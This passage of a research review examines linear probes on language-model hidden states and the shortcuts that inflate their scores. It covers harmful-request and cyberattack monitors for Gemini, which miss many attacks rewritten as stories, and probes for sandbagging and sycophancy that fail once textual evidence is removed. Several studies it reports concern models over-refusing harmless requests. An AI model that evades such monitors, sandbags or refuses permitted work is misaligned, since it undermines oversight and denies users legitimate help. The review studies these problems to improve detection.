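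The paper recommends repeating the analysis on many randomised networks and checking whether the trained network's score exceeds theirs. With 20 randomised networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. Researchers can also randomise a single block of layers to test whether that block matters.

If a probe is more accurate on the trained network than on an untrained one, training has made the labels easier to read. This doesn't show that the probe reads the intended class, because training could equally have made a shortcut easier to read.

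### Baselines that use only words or length

A probe can also be compared with a classifier trained on the text alone, usually logistic regression on TF-IDF features, which count the words in each text and give more weight to words that are rare in the collection. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports that such a classifier reached an AUROC of 0.903 for toxic comments and 0.981 for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Similar probe scores on these datasets would not be evidence that the hidden states represent anything beyond vocabulary.

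Response length can be enough to separate the classes. *Latent Safety Probes* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on requests with different conversational personas. In one Llama model, response length alone reached an AUROC of 0.995, and the probe beat the length baseline in only one of four model families. In an earlier part of the study, probes could also rely on item numbers in the prompts that correlated with the labels, and on requests that appeared in both the training and test data. Li and colleagues corrected both problems in a follow-up experiment.

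*REACT* (2026) compares probes with text baselines on pairs of safe and unsafe chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. The best probe on early hidden states scored 0.698, lower than length alone (0.826) and TF-IDF (0.966). But the TF-IDF classifier seems to have received the whole chain of thought while the probe received only its beginning, so the gap overstates the advantage of words over hidden states.

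When a word-based classifier does as well as a probe on a dataset, the two may still use different information. Testing both on texts with misleading words can reveal the difference. *Structured but Silent* (2026) does this for probes that predict which capabilities a request calls for. On ordinary requests, the probe for Llama 3.1 8B was right 94% of the time and the text baselines 83% to 86%. On 220 deliberately deceptive requests, the probe's accuracy fell to 60% and the baselines' to between 36% and 39%. The probe therefore used information that the baselines lacked, although it lost about a third of its accuracy.

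Another solution is to measure how much the probe adds to the text baseline. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), a probe for a 4-billion-parameter model reached an AUROC of 0.814, and a text baseline reached 0.778. Adding the probe's score to the baseline raised its AUROC by 0.037, so most of what the probe could predict was also predictable from the text. The probes' advantage over text features was larger in *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), which uses probes to find unsafe texts that a safety classifier has missed. The probes caught 29% to 81% of these texts, depending on the classifier and dataset, while TF-IDF features caught 7% to 56%. The probes led by at least 21.6 percentage points in all six comparisons.

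How researchers combine the features also matters. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes a probe that combined 24,576 numbers from the hidden states with a handful of surface features. The surface features received only 0.011% of the weight, so the probe performed like one without them. Compressing the hidden states before adding the surface features fixed this.

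### Matched pairs

Researchers can use matched pairs to hold a shortcut constant instead of measuring it. The two inputs in a pair belong to different classes but are otherwise as similar as possible, like the XSTest questions about killing a person and killing a Python process.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* applies this to probes for whether a model's answer is correct. Such a probe could succeed by recognising hard questions, since the model gets more of them wrong. The hidden states seemed to add 0.153 to the AUROC of a baseline that used the probabilities of the model's own words, but they added only about 0.05 once the baseline also included features of the question.

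The paper then compares right and wrong answers to the same question, so the question's difficulty is the same for both. The probe gave the right answer the higher score in 74% of 73 held-out pairs, against 52% for the baseline. With so few pairs, the true figure could be from about 64% to 83%, but even 64% is better than guessing. The probe's score seems to depend on both difficulty and correctness.

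### Malicious-input probes on new data

Researchers can also test a probe on data from a new source, where shortcuts learned from the training collections may no longer work. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) did this for probes that detect malicious requests. They trained linear classifiers on the last-layer hidden state of each request's last token. The harmless requests came from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, and the malicious ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions.

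On held-out requests from the same collections, accuracy was above 98% for all seven models. On malicious requests from two new collections, it fell to between 0% and 31% for HarmBench and between 0.4% and 43% for AdvBench. On harmless requests from Dolly, also new to the probes, it was 79% to 95%. The probes labelled most unfamiliar requests harmless, whether or not they were malicious. One likely reason is that ForbiddenQuestions contains questions, whereas AdvBench and HarmBench consist mostly of instructions, like the harmless Alpaca set.

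To test whether form mattered more than content, Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o to replace the harmful parts of malicious requests while keeping the grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original requests still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless versions. After GPT-4o also rephrased the harmless versions, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless. The probes wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe prompts, which contain words such as "kill".

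Changing the layer or classifier made little difference. A probe on Gemma's first layer, which had processed the text very little, was 94% accurate on familiar collections and 24% accurate on AdvBench. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models whether a request was safe, they answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time on Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench. The models could therefore distinguish safe requests from unsafe ones, but the probes relied on an easier distinction that fitted the training labels just as well.

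These experiments show that the probes were unusable for flagging malicious requests in new data, but the probes' directions may still have contained information about harm. Each new collection held only one class, so Wang and colleagues could report only accuracy at a fixed threshold. That accuracy can fall sharply even when malicious requests still score higher than harmless ones.

Li and colleagues' follow-up experiment supports this more favourable reading. They applied harmful-request probes unchanged to a new source that contained both classes and obtained an AUROC of 0.873 to 0.886. A TF-IDF classifier trained on the same task reached only 0.607. Harmfulness probes can therefore transfer to new sources much better than word counts do, at least for ranking requests.

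### Harmfulness in an untrained OLMo model

In an exploratory report on the forum LessWrong, Maruyama and Pace used both new data and an untrained network as controls. They tracked how harmfulness is represented in Olmo 3 7B, a language model whose developers published checkpoints from throughout its training. At layer 15 of 39 checkpoints, they computed difference-of-means directions between Alpaca prompts and seven categories of harmful prompts, such as violence and financial crime. Each category had up to 1,000 training prompts and 150 test prompts.

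The probe's AUROC was already above 0.9 at the earliest checkpoints, including near initialisation, and stayed close to its maximum, although the researchers had expected it to rise as the model learned. A network with random weights can't have learned to represent harm, but it does give different tokens different vectors. Words that occur mainly in harmful prompts therefore shift the average hidden state of those prompts, which is enough for a probe to distinguish them from other prompts.

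To remove this cue, Maruyama and Pace had a language model reword the test prompts without changing their meaning. On the reworded prompts, AUROC early in training fell to between 0.6 and 0.8. It then rose unevenly during training and was high again in the final chat models. So the late scores are better evidence of learned meaning than the early ones, even though the two were nearly the same on the original test.

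The rewritten prompts kept much of their sentence structure, which may explain why early scores were still above chance. The untrained network scored about 0.5 to 0.7 on Wang and colleagues' malicious requests and their harmless versions, which share a structure. A control that removes one shortcut can also introduce another. When the harmless versions were also rephrased, early scores went up again, because the two classes now differed in structure.

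### Removing textual evidence of a behaviour

Probes for a model's own behaviour have a similar problem. To study sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, researchers often instruct the model to do so, and a probe can then detect the instruction instead of the behaviour.

*Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, a 2026 study, measures how much probes for sandbagging, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and bias depend on text that reveals the behaviour, such as system prompts and chains of thought. It filters out this text, as researchers already do when they test monitors that read only a model's output. The probes' AUROC fell by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

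The study also trained models to show a behaviour without ever mentioning it. On these models, probes scored 0.58 for bias, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered tests, and 0.51 for sandbagging, compared with 0.89. A score of 0.51 is practically guessing, and a monitor that reads hidden states would be most useful in this case because the text gives no warning. Some of the drop could come from the extra training, which changes the hidden states as well as removing the evidence. Even so, a score of 0.89 on instructed models is a poor estimate of how well a probe will detect uninstructed sandbagging.

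### Changes in style, topic and source

A new dataset usually differs from the old one in several ways. Mishra and colleagues separated some of these differences for probes that detect wrong medical answers. They rewrote each exam question in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's language, clinical shorthand and internet slang. The probes were trained on textbook prose and had a baseline average AUROC of 0.775.

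| Change from the training data | Average drop in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Different medical specialties | 0.03 |
| Different writing style | 0.10 |
| Different exam collection (MMLU-medical) | 0.12 |
| Different exam collection (MedMCQA) | 0.21 |

The question format didn't explain the large drop on MedMCQA. Rewriting 100 of its questions in the style of the training exam changed AUROC only from 0.561 to 0.559. Mishra and colleagues suspect that the way MedMCQA's wrong answers were written caused the drop, but they inferred this by eliminating other explanations and didn't test it.

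A drop like this can occur because the new hidden states separate the classes along a different direction, or because they no longer separate them well along any direction. To test the second possibility, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, altered true and false statements and trained new probes on the results. They added typos, changed the word order to resemble that of Yoda from *Star Wars*, or translated the statements into French and Spanish. On the simplest statements, probes for Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.96 or more before the changes. The more surprising the altered text was to the model, the lower the new probes scored. This held across ten models, so better probe training alone wouldn't restore the full separation.

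Earlier researchers had found that truthfulness probes trained on ordinary statements failed on negated ones. When Haller and colleagues trained nonlinear probes on negated statements, the probes did as well on them as on the originals. The hidden states therefore still separated true from false, and the earlier failures came from the probes.

Changes to the network can also shift hidden states. To simulate this, Sahoo and colleagues scaled the hidden states of 2,000 held-out online comments to length 1, then added random noise. A toxicity classifier's AUROC fell from 0.85–0.90 to about 0.50, but its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. The classifier was more than 80% confident in 72% of its mistakes, so an operator who watched only its confidence could easily miss the failure.

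Sahoo and colleagues describe the damaging amount of noise as a rotation of about 1 degree. But their formula adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each of at least 896 coordinates, which gives the noise a total length of about 0.6 and turns the vector by about 31 degrees. The noise was also independent for each comment, whereas retraining a model tends to move related inputs together. Sahoo and colleagues caution that real updates may behave differently, and Tsatsos's old probes kept most of their AUROC on real successor models despite rotations of up to 35 degrees. The experiment is better evidence that a probe can remain confident when it fails than that small updates break probes.

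### Long contexts and lookalike requests in Gemini

Google has used probes to monitor real traffic. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts, then tested them on prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens, with the attack request placed before, within or after large amounts of code.

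The standard linear probe averages its score over all tokens, and it missed 99% of attacks in long prompts. If 90 tokens in a prompt of 900,000 contain the attack, they get only a ten-thousandth of the weight in the average, so the probe can score each of them correctly and still miss the attack.

Taking the highest score instead of the average avoids this dilution but makes false alarms more likely, because a long prompt gives a probe many chances to react to something harmless. One linear probe that used the maximum of a running average missed only 1.7% of long attacks, but it flagged 13.6% of long harmless prompts. As a compromise, Kramár and colleagues selected a design that passes each hidden state through a small neural network, computes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest one.

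| Classifier | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts | False alarms on harmless lookalikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 11.4% |
| Attention probe (learned weighted average) | 87.9% | 0.0% | 10.1% |
| Attention probe also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 7.0% |
| Selected design, trained on short prompts | 3.0% | 1.2% | 6.7% |
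| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the prompt | 6.1% | 0.7% | 14.1% |

The lookalikes are short, harmless but borderline security questions, such as how attackers carried out the 2017 breach at the credit agency Equifax. Every classifier flagged them far more often than ordinary short prompts. The selected probe flagged 6.7% of lookalikes and 0.7% of ordinary prompts. Including similar lookalikes in the probes' training data did not eliminate these false alarms. Even Gemini 2.5 Flash, which can reason about the request in words, wrongly flagged 14.1% of the lookalikes.

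Adding long prompts to the training data cut the attention probe's miss rate on such prompts from 87.9% to 1.3%, but training cost 22 times as much. The selected design achieved nearly the same improvement without any long training prompts. Mishra and colleagues found a smaller benefit from broader training data. Training on all four writing styles instead of only textbook prose, with the same number of medical facts, raised AUROC on the other three styles by 0.061 on average and lowered it on textbook prose by at most 0.03.

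Probes add very little computation, because the model computes the hidden states anyway. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their best probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model used as a classifier. They also combined the two, using the probe's result in clear cases and sending uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. With about 8% of prompts sent on, the combination had a lower error than either classifier alone, though the margins of error were wide. Their findings informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini.

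Deliberate evasion remains hard to detect. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote attack requests as stories, the selected probe missed 42% of them and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%.

### Whether the network uses what the probe reads

Most of these controls test one suspected shortcut at a time. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, instead include many features in one probe. This encoding probe works in the opposite direction to an ordinary one, reconstructing the hidden states from known features of the input. For requests to a chat model, the features might be length, vocabulary and harmfulness. If adding harmfulness to the other two improves the reconstruction, the hidden states vary with harmfulness in a way that length and vocabulary don't explain. Shen and colleagues found that syntax and vocabulary each contributed independently in text and speech models. Like reverse R²,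 the method measures how much of the hidden state a feature accounts for, but it can also compare correlated features directly.

Neither an ordinary probe nor an encoding probe tests what later layers do with the information, so even a feature with a large independent contribution may have no effect on the network's answer.

A probe that detects harmful requests can be a poor predictor of whether a model's response will be unsafe, because the model can answer a harmful request safely. Li and colleagues give the example of a user who asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for a graphic depiction of domestic violence. A probe for harmful requests gave a score of 0.998, while a second probe, trained on the same model to predict unsafe responses, gave 0.069. Both probes were right, since the request was harmful and the model refused it.

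An operator who wants to predict responses should therefore train a probe on labelled responses. Before the model generated any text, Li and colleagues' response probe predicted its responses with an AUROC of 0.983, and 0.973 among harmful requests alone, where detecting harm doesn't help predict the response. But if the model refuses some topics more readily than others, the probe could have relied on the topic of the request without detecting anything the model uses to determine its response.

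## Studies of inputs near the boundary between classes

Li and colleagues predicted a model's responses with a probe trained on labelled responses. A stronger hypothesis is that an input's position between two class clouds determines what the network does with it, which would make such labels unnecessary. If so, a chat model refuses the Python question because the question's hidden state is too close to those of harmful requests. A probe fitted only on plainly harmful and plainly harmless requests should then predict which borderline requests the model will refuse.

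### Reaction times and prediction depth

The measure d' comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to explain how people judge uncertain evidence. The theory places a boundary on a scale of evidence, with a different response on each side. Evidence near the boundary could easily have come from either kind of stimulus, so people should take longer to respond to it. Ritchie and Carlson (2016), in *Neural Decoding and “Inner” Psychophysics*, proposed measuring the distance to this boundary with linear classifiers fitted to brain activity.

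In two experiments, people judged as quickly as possible whether an object was animate. In the first, which used 92 objects, people responded faster to objects whose patterns of brain activity lay farther from a classifier's boundary between animate and inanimate, although the brain scans and the reaction times came from different people. The second, reported in *Emerging Object Representations in the Visual System Predict Reaction Times for Categorization*, used 24 objects and tracked brain activity over time. Distance from the boundary began to predict reaction times around when the classifier was most accurate. In both experiments, however, the correlation came mainly from the animate objects.

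An ordinary image classifier does the same amount of computation for every image, so it has no comparable reaction time. *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur, 2021) instead measures the layer at which the classifier's answer stops changing. After each layer, the image is classified by a vote among the 30 training images with the nearest hidden states. The prediction depth is the earliest layer from which this vote always matches the network's final answer. For example, if the votes from the input onwards are cat, dog, cat, dog, dog and dog, and the network answers "dog", the depth is 3, counting the input as 0.

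Baldock and colleagues trained 250 networks on different random selections of the same images and compared their predictions for images left out of training. The networks nearly always agreed on images with low prediction depth, and the minimum level of agreement fell linearly with depth. An image's depth in a single network also predicted how closely 24 other networks agreed with each other on that image. Images with low depth had larger margins, and the networks classified them correctly more often.

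But for some images, the predictions settled early on the wrong class, and most of the networks made the same mistake. Such an image lies inside the wrong cloud, far from any boundary. The Python question could be a similar case. If the model refuses it confidently, a search for requests near the boundary would miss it.

In both earlier studies, the boundary separated the classes that the people or networks were choosing between. The people judged whether things were animate, and the networks output image classes. A chat model outputs only words, so an input's distance from a harmfulness boundary may be much less related to the model's answers.

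### Harmless prompts that probes label malicious

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, studied Llama3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They used 100 malicious prompts from WildJailbreak, 100 harmless ones from Alpaca and 100 from OR-Bench, whose prompts are harmless but sound risky. In each layer, they trained a support vector machine and a small neural network on the last token's hidden state to separate the malicious prompts from the Alpaca prompts. Both classifiers did this well, but they treated the OR-Bench prompts much like the malicious ones.

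Zhang and colleagues also applied Llama's output layer to its intermediate hidden states to see which words scored highest. They found words such as "sure" and "glad" for the Alpaca prompts, "sorry" and "unfortunately" for the malicious prompts, and a mixture for the OR-Bench prompts. They concluded that models over-refuse because the hidden states of the OR-Bench prompts overlap with those of malicious prompts.

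The models' refusal rates fit this explanation poorly. Llama refused 65% of the hardest OR-Bench prompts, Qwen 19% and Mistral 15%. The classifiers treated OR-Bench prompts as malicious in all three models, yet Qwen and Mistral answered most of the hardest ones. The 100 probed prompts may not be typical of the hardest ones, but models generally refuse OR-Bench's other prompts even less often.

The result also depends on the classifiers' training data. Alpaca prompts rarely mention anything dangerous, so a classifier can separate them from malicious prompts by detecting risky vocabulary, which OR-Bench prompts also contain. Tsatsos trained probes on XSTest, where the safe prompts also sound risky, and these probes flagged less than half of the OR-Bench prompts he used.

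Zhang and colleagues then used the overlap to adjust safety training. Their method gives less weight to malicious examples whose hidden states resemble those of over-refusal prompts. It also inserts the beginning of a harmful answer before each refusal in the training data, so that the model learns to refuse with more context. The first figure in each pair below is for the original model and the second for the retrained one:

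| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 40% → 25% | 14% → 9% |
| Mistral-7B | 14% → 21% | 46% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15% → 15% | 18% → 17% |

Llama improved on both measures. Mistral became much safer but refused more harmless prompts. By comparison, a competing method reduced successful attacks on Mistral to 4% but made it refuse 81% of harmless prompts. Qwen hardly changed. These results support the method as a compromise between safety and helpfulness, but they don't show that overlap caused the original refusals, because the training changed more than the overlap.

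### Selecting prompts by their hidden states

If position determines refusal, researchers should be able to find prompts that a model will refuse without running the model on all of them and reading its answers. Pan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs*, tried this with a method called RASS:

1. A language model writes toxic prompts in seven languages and rewrites them as harmless prompts that still sound risky. A filter removes any that remain toxic.
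2. The researchers collect 120 harmless prompts per language that several models commonly refuse. These serve as anchors.
3. They compress the hidden states of the target model to a few principal components and draw a line from the mean of the toxic anchors to the mean of the refused harmless ones.
4. They score every other rewritten prompt by the cosine between this line and the prompt's displacement from its toxic original, then keep the highest scorers.

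Pan and colleagues merged the selections for several models into a benchmark of 8,400 prompts. On its English prompts, refusal rates compared with those for the unselected pool as follows:

| Model | Unselected prompts | Selected prompts |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2 7B | 6.0% | 61.3% |
| LLaMA2 13B | 5.7% | 32.8% |
| LLaMA2 70B | 5.6% | 35.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 5.2% | 8.8% |
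| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 1.3% | 2.4% |
| ChatGLM3 6B | 1.5% | 4.3% |
| Baichuan2 13B | 0.3% | 1.6% |

The selection worked very well for the LLaMA2 models, but the other models still answered more than 90% of the selected prompts. The effect also depended on language. LLaMA2 7B refused 61% of the selected prompts in English, 16% in Japanese and 1% in Italian.

Pan and colleagues describe the selected prompts as lying near the safety boundary, and their two-dimensional plots support this. But the score measures only direction, so a prompt that has moved just past the boundary gets the same score as one that has moved far beyond it in the same direction. The anchors are prompts that models refuse, so the method may be finding prompts on the same topics as the anchors, and a search for similar wording might work equally well.

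They also trained two models on the selected prompts with direct preference optimisation, a method that uses pairs of better and worse answers. LLaMA2's refusal rate on 1,000 OR-Bench prompts fell from 76.5% to 73.8% with the selected prompts and to 75.1% with randomly chosen ones. Qwen2.5's rate fell from 52.3% to 49.5% with the selected prompts and to 50.8% with random ones. Training on the selected prompts therefore reduced refusals slightly more, but both models still refused nearly as often as before.

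### Refusals that depend on the task

Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, placed sensitive text inside harmless tasks. For example, "Analyse the sentiment of: 'How to kill a person?'" only requires the model to judge the text's tone. They counted any refusal of such a task as an over-refusal, whatever the text contains. Their main dataset for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 48 over-refusals, all in translation or sentiment analysis, 75 refusals of harmful requests, and 157 harmless requests that the model answered.

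The hidden states clustered mainly by task. The silhouette score for tasks reached 0.45 at layer 12, while the score for separating refused from answered requests within a task peaked at 0.17 in a later layer. The over-refused requests lay among the answered requests for the same task rather than among the refused harmful ones.

Maskey and colleagues then compared two directions, both starting at the mean of the answered harmless requests. The harmful-refusal direction led to the mean of the refused harmful requests, and the over-refusal direction led to the mean of the over-refused ones. At layer 17 the cosine between them was 0.41, an angle of about 66 degrees. The over-refusal direction also varied by task. In a larger dataset with 12 tasks, the best single direction captured 80% of the harmful-refusal directions across tasks but only 47% of the over-refusal directions.

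This contrast was much weaker in other models, at 79% and 75% for Qwen2.5-7B and 74% and 67% for Gemma-3-4B. On the larger dataset, the cosine between the two kinds of refusal direction was 0.67 in Llama and 0.90 in Gemma, where the directions almost coincided. Maskey and colleagues therefore consider the over-refusal result established only for Llama.

The task certainly affected Llama's behaviour. It refused 37% of the harmless translation requests and 24% of the requests for keywords, but at most 1.6% of the requests to label parts of speech or shuffle words or letters. The evidence from the hidden states is less clear. The answered requests include ordinary text from Alpaca, so part of the small distance between answered and refused requests may reflect sensitive content rather than refusal. A probe distinguished over-refusals from refusals of harmful requests almost perfectly from the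 first layer, but Maskey and colleagues warn that it may have detected differences in wording.

Removing the harmful-refusal direction from Llama's hidden states reduced over-refusals from 55% to 25%, but refusals of harmful requests fell even further, from 65% to 20%. An alternative that adjusts the hidden states separately for each task was more selective. It eliminated the over-refusals, but refusals of harmful requests still fell by more than half, to 30%.

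### How over-refused prompts can belong to both clouds

These results seem to conflict. Zhang and colleagues found over-refusal prompts among the malicious prompts, while Maskey and colleagues found them among the answered prompts. In Pan and colleagues' plots, over-refusal prompts form a separate cluster near the border, and many prompts in the full OR-Bench collection lie close to plainly harmless ones.

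The first two findings are compatible, because a probe and a distance can assign the same hidden state to different classes. Suppose that each hidden state has one coordinate for the task and one for harmfulness:

- answered translation requests lie at (10, 0)
- answered requests for sentiment analysis lie at (−10, 0)
- refused harmful requests lie at (0, 2)
- over-refused translation requests lie at (10, 1.2)

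With equal numbers of requests for the two tasks, the mean of the answered requests is (0, 0). A difference-of-means probe therefore does not use the task and has its boundary at a harmfulness of 1, so it labels the over-refused requests harmful. By distance, however, these requests belong with the answered ones, since they are only 1.2 away from the answered translation requests and about 10 away from the harmful requests.

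A classifier trained on two classes must choose one of them, so its output can't show that over-refusal prompts form a third group. The studies also used different prompts. OR-Bench contains complete requests, while Maskey and colleagues embedded sensitive text in a task. The exact token position may also matter, as it did for the over-refused requests that Zhao and colleagues examined.

### Hallucinations that overlap with correct answers

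*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that some hallucinations, which are plausible but false answers, result from the same process as correct answers. For example, a model that strongly associates Barack Obama with Chicago might say that he was born there. When the question is about someone obscure, the model has no strong association and produces little more than a guess.

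Cheang and colleagues asked LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 for the father, mother, spouse or birth date of people listed in Wikidata, 12,293 questions in all. To sort the wrong answers, they blocked the flow of information from the person's name and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. They called a wrong answer an associated hallucination if the change was greater than the average for correct answers, and an unassociated hallucination otherwise. LLaMA gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones.

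They then compared each kind of hallucination with the correct answers, using the hidden state at the last token:

| Kind of hallucination | Silhouette score (LLaMA, Mistral) | Probe AUROC (LLaMA, Mistral) |
|---|---|---|
| Associated | 0.002, −0.001 | 0.69, 0.63 |
| Unassociated | 0.40, 0.33 | 0.93, 0.92 |

A probe can classify well even when the silhouette score is near zero, but here the probes also did poorly. They still did better than guessing, so the hidden states contain some information about which associated answers are false. Each probe had only 2,000 training examples, and more data might improve it.

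The good results for detecting unassociated hallucinations may have little to do with truth. Models produce these hallucinations mostly about obscure people, whereas correct answers and associated hallucinations are more common for famous ones. For LLaMA, monthly views of a person's Wikipedia page alone distinguished unassociated hallucinations from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.87. For associated hallucinations, the AUROC was 0.48, no better than chance.

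The overlap corresponded to how the model responded to further training. Cheang and colleagues trained LLaMA to refuse 1,000 questions on which it had produced unassociated hallucinations while keeping 1,000 correct answers. On new questions, it refused 82% of those that had led to unassociated hallucinations but only 28% of those that had led to associated ones, about the same as the 29.5% for those it had previously answered correctly. Training it directly on associated hallucinations raised the refusal rate for such questions to only 33%.

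This is some of the best evidence that overlapping clouds lead to similar behaviour, but it compares whole groups. It doesn't show whether the model was more likely to refuse an individual question whose hidden state lay closer to those of unassociated hallucinations.

### Boundary distance and nearby data

In *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026) trained a linear classifier on the hidden states of frozen, pretrained image, text and multimodal networks. They then tried to change the prediction for each input by moving its hidden state step by step towards the class with the second-highest score. An attempt succeeded if the predicted class changed before the hidden state reached a maximum distance from its starting point or the steps ran out.

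They related success to two quantities. The first is the distance to the boundary,

distance = |g| / ‖∇g‖

where g is the gap between the two highest class scores and ‖∇g‖ is how quickly the gap changes per unit of movement in the steepest direction. If the gap is 6 and each unit of movement closes it by 3, the boundary is 2 units away. The second quantity is local data support, measured by the distance to the 20th nearest example of the other class. A small distance means strong support.

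On MNIST, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer differed by 0.01 in accuracy but by 65 percentage points in how often the search succeeded. Some of this gap may arise because the search had the same maximum distance for both networks, so it would succeed less often in a network whose hidden states are more spread out.

Retraining only the classifier avoids this problem because the hidden states stay the same. On film reviews encoded by BERT, classifiers with nearly the same accuracy differed by up to 33 percentage points in how often the search succeeded. An input's distance from the boundary therefore depends on both the classifier and the hidden state. Likewise, a request that is borderline for one probe may be well inside a class for another probe of equal accuracy.

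Boundary distance predicted success much better than accuracy or training loss, and adding local support improved the predictions further. Distance predicts success partly by construction, because a search with a limited range tends to succeed when the boundary is within that range. Neither the classifier nor the search uses the nearby examples, so local support can improve the predictions only by correlating with something else that affects success.

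Local support matters more directly for where the hidden state ends up, because a search can cross the boundary and stop in a region that contains no real examples. Gemou and colleagues call this an unsupported change, and it may not correspond to any realistic input. Similarly, moving a chat model's hidden state for the Python question across a harmfulness boundary would not guarantee that some rewording of the question has the same effect.

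### Answerable questions and abstention

A model's hidden states can clearly separate two classes even when its behaviour barely differs between them. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was tested on 3,369 questions, about 30% of which have no answer, for reasons such as being subjective, hypothetical or about the future. A linear probe at layer 15 distinguishes answerable from unanswerable questions with 97.4% accuracy, averaged over the two classes. The model abstains on 24% of the unanswerable questions and 27% of the answerable ones.

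The position of individual questions doesn't explain the difference. A question's score is its position along the line joining the two class means, and lower scores mean less answerable. The unanswerable questions that the model answered had a mean score of −1.82, and those on which it abstained had a mean of −1.47. The model was therefore a little more likely to answer questions that scored as more clearly unanswerable, but the two groups overlap heavily, with a d' of only about 0.3.

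The labels may exaggerate the mismatch, since a model can reasonably discuss a hypothetical question and may rightly abstain on an answerable question about an obscure fact. The two kinds of question also come from different sources, so the probe could be detecting style rather than answerability. Whichever it detects, its score is a poor predictor of when this model will abstain, and these problems are further reasons not to use it for that.

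### Selection by behaviour or by geometry

To test whether position predicts behaviour, researchers have to choose inputs without using either. Most of these studies used at least one of them:

| Study | Basis for choosing or grouping the inputs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | A benchmark designed to provoke refusals, and harmless prompts screened for refusals | Position |
| Pan and colleagues | Position along a direction built from refused prompts | Refusal rate |
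| Maskey and colleagues | The model's own answers and refusals | Position |
| Cheang and colleagues | Correctness and the effect of blocking information | Position, then refusals after training |
| Gemou and colleagues | Standard datasets | Success of a search that depends on position |

Zhang and colleagues removed any Alpaca prompt that might lead to over-refusal. The remaining harmless prompts were therefore plainly worded and certain to be answered, while the OR-Bench prompts had risky wording and were more likely to be refused. Either the wording or the likelihood of refusal could explain a difference in position between the two sets.

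The choice of comparison group can greatly change how well position appears to predict refusal. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 harmless requests sound risky and have representations close to those of harmful requests, while the other 500 lie far away. The model refuses 100 of the risky-sounding requests, for reasons unrelated to their exact position, and answers the rest. If researchers compare the 100 refused requests with the 500 plain ones, position predicts refusal with an AUROC of 1. The AUROC is 0.78 over all 1,000 requests and 0.5, the level of chance, among the 500 risky-sounding ones. Only the last figure measures how well position predicts which borderline requests the model will refuse.

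Pan and colleagues avoided part of this problem by selecting prompts before measuring refusals, so their results for LLaMA2 are predictions about new prompts. But the refused anchors had already added information about behaviour, so the results don't show that a boundary between harmful and harmless requests would have been enough to make them. Cheang and colleagues sorted hallucinations by how strongly the answer depended on the person's name, which makes it less surprising that associated hallucinations resembled correct answers. They point out that disrupting the hidden states directly, which played no part in the sorting, also affected associated hallucinations and correct answers similarly.

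### A test for individual requests

A direct test would start with a large set of harmless requests that sound risky, chosen without knowledge of their hidden states or the model's answers. Researchers would train a probe on other requests, fix its layer, token position and threshold, and record each borderline request's margin before the model answers. Because a model may refuse a borderline request on some attempts and answer it on others, they would sample several answers to each request and measure how the refusal rate varies with the margin.

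The test should compare requests within the same topic and task. Otherwise a probe could succeed by detecting that a request is a translation, which Llama refuses more often than word shuffling. The test should also include a text baseline, to check that the margin improves on predictions from the wording alone.

Researchers need to check whether an input's margin depends on their choice of probe. Singh, Keane and Pakrashi (2026), in *Robust Ambiguity Detection (RAD) From Model- and Feature-Space Consistency*, point out that a single model's margin can't show whether equally good models would agree. They train many models of similar accuracy and apply each to an input and to slightly altered versions of it. One score measures agreement between the models, and another measures how stable each model's predictions are across the altered versions. They tested this mainly on small classifiers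 for tabular data, but the same procedure could identify requests for which the choice of probe affects the margin.

Measuring the margin in several layers would help too. Sim and Park found that their probes' success came mostly from how far a prompt lay on the unsafe side, and in how many layers. Movement from one layer to the next added little. On three collections of harder prompts, the AUROC of their best single-layer probes fell from 0.941 to 0.868. But they scored the probes against labels for the prompts, so even a perfect score wouldn't have shown which prompts the models refuse.

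The number of refusals limits the precision of such a test. At Mistral's refusal rate of 15%, 1,000 borderline requests would yield about 150 refusals, enough to measure an AUROC of 0.6 to within about 0.05. With only 48 refusals and a similar number of answered requests, the margin of error would be more than twice as large, and an AUROC of 0.6 would be hard to distinguish from chance.

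## Experiments that train a network to reduce class overlap

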